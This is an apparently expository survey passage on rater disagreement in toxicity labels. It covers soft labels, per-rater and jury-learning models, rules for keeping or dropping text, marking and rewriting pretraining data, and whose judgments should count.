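For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether its comments were sexist. The raters disagreed on 34% of the comments. To test the effect of soft labels, the researchers trained two Arabic language models on majority labels and on soft labels, then compared the predicted share of raters who would call each comment sexist with the actual share. They measured the error by Manhattan distance, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the difference between the two shares, so it runs from 0 (a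 perfect match) to 2.

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight. This is probably because soft labels make a scorer less confident on all comments. If its predicted probability that a comment is sexist drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the distance falls from 0.57 to 0.27 when two of three raters called the comment sexist, but rises from 0.10 to 0.40 when all three did.

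A scorer that had learned which comments divide people would be uncertain only about those. The researchers paired randomly chosen contested and unanimous comments and measured how often the scorer was less certain about the contested one. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 58% to 65% for models trained on majority labels, 60% to 66% for those trained on soft labels, and about 59% to 60% for a simple baseline based only on which words occur. A developer who used this uncertainty to select contested text for human review would miss much of it and select a good deal of uncontroversial text.

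A language model can also estimate the share of raters who would call a comment sexist without being trained to do so. When Bazaid and Zubiaga asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three raters would call a comment sexist, its average distance from the real share was 0.40, compared with 0.47 when they asked for a yes or no. Smaller Arabic models did badly on the question, and one answered "3" for almost every comment.

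### One output per rater

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a model that predicts each rater's answer separately. A shared part, based on BERT, turns a post into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each rater turns those numbers into a predicted answer. When the model trains on a post, only the layers of the people who rated it count towards the loss, but every rating helps to improve the shared part. For a new post, the model predicts every rater's answer, and the developer can combine the predictions by majority vote or any other rule.

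The researchers used 18 people's hate speech ratings of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. They compared this design with two others that also predict each rater's answer. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that raters judged hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags).

| Model | F1 on the majority label | F1 on individual ratings | Training time |
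|---|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, one layer for all raters | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 minutes |
| Shared model, one layer per rater | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

Models that predicted each rater's label and then took a vote worked better than models trained on the majority label, even at predicting that majority label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues think majority labels are inconsistent when different people rate different posts. If one panel finds a phrase hateful and another does not, two similar posts containing it get opposite labels, even though each rater was consistent.

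The improvement came entirely from precision, which rose from 50% to 59%, while recall fell from 69% to 60%. The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts. In 58% of these, the majority-trained model had wrongly flagged a harmless post, usually one containing a slur or the name of a social group. In another 22%, it had caught a hateful post that the new model missed. Used as a filter, the new model would therefore wrongly remove less text about minorities but let more hate speech through.

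The spread of the predicted answers also shows how unsure the model is. It correlated with the raters' actual disagreement at roughly 0.47, better than standard measures of a model's confidence. That looks more promising than the Arabic results, but the Gab posts may have been easier to separate. The study's averages imply that about nine in ten of the model's correct answers were confident judgments that a post was harmless. Telling obviously harmless posts from disputed ones is much easier than finding disputes in a collection where 42% of comments are sexist by majority vote.

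Raters can differ in simple ways. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had labelled for moral values such as fairness and loyalty. A model that ignored who was rating scored 62.6 macro F1 at predicting individual answers. Adding three numbers per rater, which record only how readily that person chooses each of the three possible answers, raised the score to 66.8. Giving each rater a full layer raised it to 72.8. So more than a third of the improvement came from knowing how readily each person uses a label, and the rest from how each person responds to the content.

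#### When each person rates only a few texts

Giving each rater a separate layer requires many ratings from each person. The Gab raters judged an average of about 4,800 posts each. In a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, some of the 82 raters had judged fewer than 100, and separate layers did worse than majority labels for four of six emotions. Some raters had never used the rarer labels, so their layers had no positive examples to learn from. Muhumuza and colleagues also got disappointing results with one output for each of 106 raters.

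Toxicity datasets often have thousands of raters who each judge about 20 comments. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and learns one output per group. The study reports that this takes less computation and is more accurate than learning one output per rater. The groups come from the ratings alone, so the method needs no personal information, but a developer who wants to give more weight to the targets of abuse cannot tell which group those raters are in.

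### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose whose predicted answers count. They trained their model on the comments collected by Kumar and colleagues, and it works in four steps:

1. The model represents the comment, the rater and each of the rater's demographic groups as lists of numbers. It learns to combine them into a prediction of that person's rating, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
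2. The developer describes a jury, for example twelve seats of which six go to women and four to Black raters.
3. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description from the real raters in the dataset, predicts each juror's rating of the new comment, and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The final score is the median of the 100 averages. In the study, a score of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counted as toxic.

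The model can work with 20 ratings per person because it shares information between similar raters. Streaming services predict a viewer's opinion of a film in much the same way, using the opinions of people with similar tastes.

In the invented example, giving group B four of the twelve seats instead of three would typically reverse both decisions at a cut-off of 40%. The program can automatically find the smallest change in the jury that reverses a decision.

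#### How well it predicts individual raters

On comments left out of the training data, the model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same answer for everyone. A version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement, and individual habits for the rest. This fits the earlier evidence that demographics predict individuals only weakly.

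The improvement was largest for the raters whose judgments the standard classifier predicted least accurately. Jury learning reduced the average error from 1.12 points to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

#### What the 14% figure means

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed those of 16 moderators. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original rater pool, which was 74% white. Their decisions differed from the standard classifier's on an average of 13.6% of comments (often quoted as 14%). Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose outcome changed and 37% of the time on the others.

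The comparison changed both the people whose answers counted and the model that predicted those answers, so the 14% cannot all be attributed to the choice of jurors. To isolate the jury's effect, the researchers could have run the same model with a jury that matched the original pool. The comments also came from a collection chosen to divide people, so a new jury would probably change fewer decisions on ordinary web text.

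### Models that use the rater's group and the target's group

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, avoid modelling individuals. Their model takes a text x, the rater's group a, and the group t that the text is about. It starts from a shared representation of the text, h(x), and adds an adjustment for each group:

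z = h(x) + u<sub>a</sub> + v<sub>t</sub>

The model uses one small layer for the rater's group and one for the target's group to turn z into scores, then converts their sum into the probability that a member of group a would call the text toxic. When a Black rater rates a post about Asian people, the rating updates only the shared part, the parts for Black raters and the parts for Asian targets. With four groups, the model needs eight small layers instead of one for each of the 16 pairings, some of which have very few ratings.

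After training, the developer sets a weight π(a, t) for each group of raters when the text is about group t. The weights for each target add up to 1:

P(toxic) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a, t) × P(toxic according to group a)

For the invented insult to group B, moving from equal weights to full weight on B would raise the result from 55% to 90%. Changing the weights does not require retraining.

The researchers put all the weight on the targeted group and tested the model on a hate-speech dataset. Macro F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model that receives the rater's group as extra words in the text and 0.49 for one that uses only the target's group. The gap between the highest and lowest recall across groups was 0.17, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 in the other two models. Learning from every rating instead of one majority label per group made little difference to macro F1 (0.65 and 0.64).

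In practice, nobody labels the target of each web page by hand. When a program guessed the target instead, the model's macro F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.59, though it still outperformed the others. The researchers also left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because too few ratings paired them as raters and targets, so a method meant to represent minorities can fail to cover the smallest ones.

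The design also has a gap that affects African American English, because its weights depend on whom a text is about. A harmless post about dinner plans isn't about any group, so members of group B would get no extra say over such a post in their own dialect unless the developer also set weights by dialect. Jury learning can also adapt its juries to the text, but the examples Gordon and colleagues give use hashtags such as #metoo, so they have the same gap.

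#### Do richer profiles help?

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) used a fuller profile of each rater, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. During training, their model moves two raters' profiles closer when they give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree. On part of Kumar and colleagues' data, the model predicted individual ratings with an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with a separate output for each rater. On a hate-speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608.

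Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from using raters' demographics on the same toxicity data. Zhang and Çöltekin attribute this to the earlier study's use of one attribute at a time and of separate layers for raters with few ratings. Another possible explanation is that Zhang and Çöltekin's model recognised individuals by their profiles without learning anything general about the groups. A profile with eight attributes may identify a rater almost as well as a name, and nearly all the raters in the hate-speech test had also appeared in training. Shuffling whole profiles among raters would distinguish between the explanations, because the profiles would still be distinctive but would no longer match the raters' demographics.

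The benefit also depends on the dataset. Xu and colleagues' model did best on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, but it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on the DICES chatbot conversations, where demographics predicted little. In their tests, jury learning was often among the better models on the other datasets but did much worse on the toxicity data, even though Gordon and colleagues had developed it on that data.

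### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the studies use different data and measures. The Learning with Disagreements series of public competitions gives every team the same data. The first competition, in 2021, covered mostly language and image tasks with little room for opinion. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the second, used only subjective tasks, on the grounds that training on combined labels is "obviously inappropriate" for them. Its topics included hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. Thirty teams submitted predictions.

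*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of LeWiDi, in which 15 teams worked on irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference. Teams could predict the share of raters who chose each answer, the answer of each named rater, or both. The three best systems first predicted each rater's answer, then added up those predictions to get the shares.

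Predicting individual ratings was much harder than predicting the share of raters who gave each answer. The irony data had 506 raters, and a baseline that always gave the most common answer got 31.6% of individual ratings wrong. The winning system got 28.9% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Most teams beat the baseline at predicting shares, where the winner's predictions had a Manhattan distance of 0.42 from the actual shares, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. Systems did far better on the two datasets with only four raters each, but the best systems there also used the raters' written explanations, so those results may not carry over to datasets that have ratings without explanations.

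The winning team fine-tuned a large language model and showed it examples of each rater's earlier answers. Those examples helped a great deal, while demographic information made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took second place, also gave a language model earlier answers from each rater, ten per person. Demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity, did help one team that used a smaller model.

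Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition shows how well a system can predict the ratings of people it was trained on. A developer who wants to represent readers in general needs to predict the judgments of people who have never rated anything, which is harder.

### Which raters the models predict well

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets and found that they did worse on raters who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, that would raise a typical error of 25 points to about 30.

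This is an awkward result for methods meant to preserve minority views, because they are least accurate for the people a majority vote would overrule. They may still serve those people better than an ordinary scorer does, as jury learning did for Black raters. The study cannot show why unusual raters are harder to predict. Some hold consistent but uncommon views, and a model that relies on similar raters' judgments will tend to pull its predictions for them towards the average. Others click carelessly, and no model could predict their ratings.

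Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference to how well their methods predicted that person's ratings. This does not necessarily contradict the trouble that separate outputs have with sparse data, because the study compared people within the same dataset and did not take ratings away from anyone to see whether predictions got worse. Most of the methods also share information between raters, which helps people with few ratings.

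### Ratings, privacy and computing costs

Collecting enough ratings is expensive. Kumar and colleagues collected half a million or more, but the model still had few from each person. Xu and colleagues tried to fill gaps for under-represented groups by asking a language model to answer as a member of each group. These invented ratings matched real ones only moderately well, and the best way to use them varied by dataset.

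Methods that use demographics also require sensitive information. Xu and colleagues counted 2,535 combinations of traits among the 17,172 raters in the toxicity data, an average of about seven people per combination. Someone who knew a rater's traits could narrow the data to a handful of records and read that person's opinions. Gordon and colleagues warn that facts such as sexual orientation could leak in this way, and suggest telling raters about the risk. Gupta and colleagues' approach reduces the risk because it needs only the rater's group for each rating, not a way to link one person's answers.

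Modeling a few raters takes little computing (the Gab model trained in 22 minutes), but predicting thousands of raters' answers for billions of pages takes much more. A developer could have a jury model score a sample of pages and train a small, ordinary scorer on its scores, much as FineWeb-Edu did with Llama's ratings. But the jury's make-up would then be fixed when the small scorer is trained. Jury models and others that keep raters' disagreement have been developed on tweets, forum comments and other short texts, so their accuracy on whole web pages is unknown.

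### Evaluation without a single correct label

Accuracy against a majority label cannot measure whether a scorer represents a minority. Suppose a test set has 100 texts like the invented insult, which 34% of the pool calls toxic. A model that labels them all harmless matches every majority label and scores 100%. A model that labels them all toxic, as most people in group B would, scores 0%.

The choice of measure can also change the rankings in a competition. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism, in which the team that ranked first against majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when the organisers compared predictions with the share of raters who chose each label.

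A single score can also hide opposite kinds of error. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra and one of the smaller trained models had similar macro F1 scores (0.80 and 0.77), but they would leave quite different corpora if used as filters. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice to women about modesty that all three raters had often judged not sexist. The smaller model more often missed sexism that was implied or phrased as advice about women's roles.

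#### Comparing shares

One alternative is to compare the predicted share of raters who chose each answer with the actual share. The earlier competitions used cross-entropy for this, but cross-entropy depends on the difficulty of the text as well as the quality of the prediction. A perfect prediction for a two-to-one split has a loss of 0.64, while a mediocre prediction of 0.6 for a text that every rater calls toxic has a loss of 0.51. The loss also becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to an answer that a rater chose.

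Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it with Manhattan distance, which is 0 for any perfect prediction. For rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. If every rater gives a comment 1 out of 5, Manhattan distance is the same for predictions of 2 and 5, while Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale, so scores from datasets with scales of different lengths are not comparable.

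All such measures are less reliable when panels are small. If 34% of a large pool would call a text toxic, a model that predicted exactly 0.34 would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.40 from random panels of three, and 0.24 from panels of ten. Much of a model's apparent error may therefore come from which raters happened to be on the panel. Comparing shares also ignores who the raters were.

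#### Comparing individual answers

Checking predictions against each rater's own answers takes identity into account, but raters are not always consistent. Xu and Jurgens cite research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, that much inconsistency between two attempts means that even a perfect model would get at least 15% of answers wrong. An error rate is hard to interpret unless some raters have judged the same texts twice.

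An average over all raters also gives most weight to the largest group. In the jury study, the standard classifier's error was 0.90 overall but 1.12 for Black raters. Reporting each group's error solves that problem when the groups are large enough, but it doesn't settle how large a gap is acceptable. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between groups without defining a fair result.

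## Keeping or dropping text when raters disagree

A scorer that preserves raters' disagreement may predict a different answer for each group of raters, but a filter must either keep the text or drop it. The developer therefore needs a selection rule that turns those predictions into one decision.

### Selection rules

The table applies five rules with a cut-off of 0.4 to the invented 80:20 pool. In this pool, 50% of group A and 10% of group B call the dialect remark toxic, while 20% of group A and 90% of group B call the insult toxic.

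| Rule | Dialect remark | Insult to group B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove if the whole pool's share exceeds 0.4 | Removed (42%) | Kept (34%) |
| Remove if the average of the two groups' shares exceeds 0.4 | Kept (30%) | Removed (55%) |
| Remove only if every group's share exceeds 0.4 | Kept (lowest share 10%) | Kept (lowest share 20%) |
| Remove if any group's share exceeds 0.4 | Removed (highest share 50%) | Removed (highest share 90%) |
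| Keep everything, but weight each text by 1 minus the pool's share | Weight 0.58 | Weight 0.66 |

The first four rules produce all four possible outcomes from the same ratings. Requiring every group to object before a text is removed protects group B's dialect, but it also lets group A keep an insult to group B in the corpus. Removing a text when any group objects lets group B get the insult removed, but it also deletes the remark if group A misreads it.

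Both rules can separate the two texts if the developer also changes the cut-off. The any-group rule removes only the insult when the cut-off is between 50% and 90%, and the every-group rule does so when it is between 10% and 20%. A developer who changes the rule therefore has to choose the cut-off again.

The any-group rule also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows, partly through chance. Suppose 10% of each group would call a harmless text toxic, and the developer estimates each group's share from three raters. A group exceeds the cut-off if at least two of its three raters call the text toxic, and the chance of that is 2.8%. With eight groups, the chance that at least one exceeds the cut-off is about 20%.

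Developers already apply a rule of this kind to automatic scorers. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm with both a language model and a small classifier, then used the higher score, so either scorer could mark a page as harmful. They wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

Weighting avoids a sharp cut-off. The developer can multiply each text's loss by its weight during training, or use the weight as the probability that the text enters the corpus. A text with a share of 39% then gets almost the same treatment as one with 41%. But the insult still gets a higher weight than the dialect remark, because the weights depend on who is in the pool. If the two groups counted equally, the remark would get a weight of 0.70 and the insult 0.45.

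In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a steeper weighting, in which a text's weight falls exponentially as its toxicity score rises. Across three tasks, including avoiding toxic output, this weighting improved the models' output only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable.

A developer can also pass the hardest cases to people. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) suggests predicting individual raters' answers to find texts that need more ratings from a particular community or that should be left to its members to decide. In a corpus of billions of pages, people could review only a small sample.

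### Marking text as toxic

The developer can also keep a toxic text and mark it, so that the model learns from it without treating it as an example to follow. Korbak and colleagues did this during pretraining by adapting conditional training, an older method for controlling what a model writes. It has three steps:

1. A scorer rates every sentence in the corpus.
2. A program puts a "good" marker before sentences on the acceptable side of a cut-off and a "bad" marker before the rest, and the model trains on all of them.
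3. When the finished model writes, it starts from the "good" marker.

Korbak and colleagues scored text with Detoxify, which was trained on the judgments of Jigsaw's raters, and chose the cut-off themselves. They scored single sentences because Detoxify was trained mostly on short comments.

The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of their output was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, a drop of 92%. Filtering gave the second-lowest score. The conditionally trained model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the other methods lost accuracy on this test. Marking the text throughout pretraining also worked better than adding the markers only for the last half or tenth of training.

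But Detoxify also scored the output, so the 92% drop may be inflated. When another language model searched for prompts to provoke offensive replies, the replies kept getting more toxic over ten rounds but stayed much less toxic than an ordinary model's.

Google marked part of the training data for a larger model, PaLM 2, with scores from a fixed version of Perspective, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024).

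Marking keeps text that a filter would delete, but it does not correct the scorer's judgments. With a cut-off of 0.4 on the whole pool's share, the dialect remark would get the "bad" marker and the insult would get the "good" one. The model could learn to understand the dialect from the remark, but when given the "good" marker, it would tend not to write in that dialect and might still produce the insult.

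A marker can also record more than "good" or "bad". Li and colleagues tested a related method that adds Perspective's score to each text, for example "toxicity: 0.1". In principle, a marker could record each group's share separately, and the developer could choose which group's standard to apply when the model writes, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Adding warnings or rewriting

Arnett and colleagues designed a milder treatment for Common Corpus, a collection of mostly 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers in the public domain. Deleting every offensive passage would remove much of its historical value, and there is little other text to replace it. Ordinary toxicity classifiers also work badly on it. The one Arnett's team tried tended to give high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or words such as "fear" and "army".

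The Celadon classifier gives each passage a score from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: discrimination based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and violence. The sum of the five scores determines how the passage is treated.

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Leave the text unchanged |
| 3 from a single category, or a total of 4 to 6 | Add a content warning |
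| 7 or more | Rewrite the text to remove the toxicity |

A language model makes nearly all the judgments. People rated about 15 passages and agreed on a single set of scores. The researchers used those scores to choose a model and refine its instructions, then had Llama 3.1 rate two million passages. They trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. Llama also writes the warnings and the new versions, and it can label a flagged passage harmless.

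The cut-offs are deliberately lenient because both Llama and Celadon can be oversensitive. Because the category scores are added together, a passage that openly promotes hatred of one race, with no other kind of harm, scores 3 and gets only a warning. A passage with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 1 gets rewritten, even though no single score reaches 3. The researchers tested how well Celadon reproduces Llama's ratings, but not how the warnings and rewriting affect a language model.

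Maini and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting harmful pages on models with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for harm, and two automatic scorers extended those ratings to the corpus. Llama 3.1 rewrote harmful pages to add context, and turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. The table shows how often models trained on each version of the pretraining data complied with harmful requests.

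| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmless text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

When the researchers also marked harmful passages and steered the model away from continuations likely to produce the marker, the rate fell to about 8%. All these figures come from models that had received safety training and then further training on school mathematics. Right after safety training, the rates were near zero for both standard and safety-pretrained models. Rewriting therefore seems to make safe behaviour last longer, an effect that would be missed by testing a chatbot only right after safety training.

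Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on harmless text did worse because it had never learned to recognise harm. They did not compare it with a model trained on a random selection of the same size, so the smaller variety of text may also have contributed. In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers found that a model trained only on safe text was again the least safe before any further training. Under ordinary text generation, the safest models were those that started on safe text and received the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Both studies tested compliance with dangerous requests, and a model that refuses such requests may still be rude.

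Rewriting can lose information as well. One page was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The published extract explains that lynching was wrong but leaves out the city and the year. When raters disagree about a text in dialect, a rewriting model might replace the dialect along with the supposed offence. The corpus would then keep the remark's topic but lose an example of how group B writes.

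### The case for filtering less

Developers still delete offensive text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing "not safe for work" content before pretraining. Two lines of research question that practice, but they measured different things.

#### Loss and benchmarks

Mohri and colleagues trained large models on unfiltered text and on five filtered versions of it. The models trained on unfiltered text eventually outperformed the others, but none of the filters was a toxicity classifier. They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a corpus of machine-written educational text, and ran three short benchmarks of science and everyday reasoning. The benchmark results were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

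Even adding documents with their words in random order helped a 330-million-parameter model if it trained long enough, except when the added text was eight times the size of the original pool. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text with parts of the network that barely affect how it processes good text.

False statements are different from junk because they compete directly with true ones. Suppose a share p of the relevant passages gives the right answer to a question. A filter keeps a fraction r of those passages and a fraction w of the wrong ones. In a simple mathematical model of the problem, filtering reduces the loss on that question by

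−ln(p + (1 − p) × w / r)

Filtering lowers the loss only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong passages than of the right ones. If it keeps a larger share, the loss rises. For example, if 90% of passages are right and the filter keeps 80% of them but only 20% of the wrong ones, the loss falls by 0.08.

This work has little direct bearing on harmful output, because a model with a lower loss may also be better at predicting abuse. The results are also weak evidence about dialect, because C4 had already passed through a word list and FineWeb-Edu contains almost no AAE. The unfiltered web is projected to outperform filtered text only at 10<sup>30</sup> operations, about 2,000 times the 2025 estimate that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest training runs. They still expect filtering to matter when computing power is limited.

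#### Harmful output

Li and colleagues measured toxic output directly, so their experiment with 4chan text is more relevant to toxicity filters. Besides steering, they tried an instruction and two kinds of further training. The table compares the models trained on clean text alone with those whose data was 10% 4chan. The first four columns of figures show Perspective scores out of 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, which contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and from RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns show losses on ordinary web text.

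| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
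| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan text made the output less toxic after steering and after every other treatment. The most convincing result comes from training on preferred replies, a common step in building chatbots. After this training, the model with 4chan text produced much less toxic output than the model without it, at almost the same loss.

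The advantage is less clear for steering, which also raised the loss more in the models with 4chan text. It is fairer to compare medium steering with 4chan text to strong steering without it, because their losses are similar. In that comparison, the model with 4chan text did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Perspective scored all of this output, so the results depend on how it measures toxicity. The benefit also depends on keeping the treatment, whether steering or further training, in place. Anyone who can download the untreated models could use them as they are, and would get more abuse from the one trained on 4chan text.

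Li and colleagues' experiment undermines the assumption that a cleaner corpus always leads to a less toxic chatbot. It is too narrow to settle whether developers should filter toxic text, although the researchers present their findings as a definitive answer.

#### Dangerous knowledge

The argument for filtering less applies only to some kinds of harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats kept models from acquiring that knowledge, even when someone later tried to train it in. The study suggests that filtering works better against knowledge than against tendencies such as toxicity, because a model needs precise facts to help build a weapon but very little information to be abusive.

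*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens, a possible compromise between keeping and dropping a document. In its tests on medical knowledge, token filtering made it easier to train models to refuse questions on the filtered subject, while filtering whole documents made this harder. But medical terms are easier to isolate than toxicity, which often depends on how a writer uses ordinary words.

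Later training can also largely erase a filter's effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether filtering out discussions of AI would make models behave better. In models that had also trained on positive examples, the difference between filtered and unfiltered versions largely disappeared after post-training. The same could happen with toxicity filters, though this experiment did not test them.

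### Publishing ratings and scores

No selection rule will suit every developer, so a dataset is more useful if developers can apply their own. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of disclosure. Most datasets include only the final label. Some add the share of raters who chose each answer, fewer include each anonymous rater's answers, and a few also describe the raters.

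The final label can hide how much individual raters disagree with it. In a dataset about emotions, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. In a dataset about whether texts were positive or negative, the average kappa with the majority label was 0.42 for white raters and 0.37 for Black raters. That difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. Differences by gender and politics were not significant.

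Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing individual ratings, adding demographic information where responsible, and documenting how raters were recruited and assigned. The public Measuring Hate Speech corpus follows much of this advice. According to *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), it contains 135,556 labels from 8,472 raters and information about both the raters and the targets of the posts. But its 39,565 posts have only about 3.4 labels each, too few to calculate reliable shares for several groups on a single post. A developer using the any-group rule would still need a model to predict the missing labels.

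Publishing individual ratings also increases the risk that someone could identify the raters. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that this risk is usually low if the publisher randomises raters' identifiers and keeps institutions and timestamps vague. That argument concerns medical datasets, whose raters are usually professionals. Crowd workers' views on racist statements are more sensitive, so identifying them could do more harm.

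Publishers can also release scores with the corpus. RedPajama-V2, described in *RedPajama* (2024), provides several quality measures for each document so that users can select their own subsets. Maini and colleagues propose a shorter "Data Safety Report Card", which shows how harm scores are distributed across a corpus and how often phrases from 14 harmful categories occur. Users need document-level scores to apply a new cut-off, and they can change raters only if the publisher also provides separate scores for different groups of raters.

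#### Requirements for a successor to Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective. Three of them bear directly on disagreement:

- **Uncertainty:** a score should reflect how much people agree about a text, not how confident the model is.
- **Transparency:** outsiders should be able to inspect the model, its training data and the instructions to raters.
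- **Legitimacy:** affected communities should help define toxicity, and developers should document and preserve systematic disagreement between groups.

A tool could meet the uncertainty requirement and still fail on legitimacy, because the share of raters who objected to a text does not show which group they belong to. The requirements also let the developer choose the final rule for keeping or dropping text.

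Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement would require more personal data. Scoring a comment in context may mean storing who wrote it, whom it targeted and what came before it. Publishing raters' demographics adds to the privacy risk, which falls partly on the groups most exposed to abuse. They released their own archive of Perspective scores with record numbers but without the texts. This protects the writers, but checking a score requires finding the original dataset, and some of the texts may no longer be available.

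They also found no lasting way to pay for such a service. Language changes, so someone would have to keep collecting ratings and testing the scorer long after an ordinary research grant ends. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the cost so that the service could continue if one withdrew. They don't estimate the cost, because it depends on the number of languages, the amount of rating work and the institution that runs the service.

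## Whose judgments should count

Every rule for keeping or dropping text gives some people's judgments more influence than others'. Researchers and developers have proposed five main answers to whose should count: most readers, the people a text targets, people who know its dialect or context, a standard the developer publishes, or no single group. The choice depends partly on whether raters who call a text toxic are reporting a fact or applying a standard.

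### Error or a different standard

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compares two disputes about a picture. If two people disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera, they mean the same things by those words, and examining the paint could show who is right. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, examining it may not help, because they may have different ideas of what art is.

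If toxicity is like the paint, some raters are wrong, and a developer should look for the people most likely to be right. If it is like art, two raters can understand a comment equally well and still disagree, so the developer needs a fair way to choose between their standards.

Perspective's definition of toxicity contains both kinds of question. It includes a prediction that a comment will make someone leave a discussion, which a researcher could in principle check by seeing who leaves. Whether the comment is disrespectful depends mostly on standards, but also on facts. A phrase can be friendly in one community and insulting in another, and an outsider can be mistaken about which.

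*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code with the same wording. People were less willing to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the features the code prohibited. Fleisig and colleagues think raters were considering the consequences, such as someone being punished. A toxicity rating may therefore depend on both the text and what the rater thinks will happen to it, and many rating tasks don't explain what will happen.

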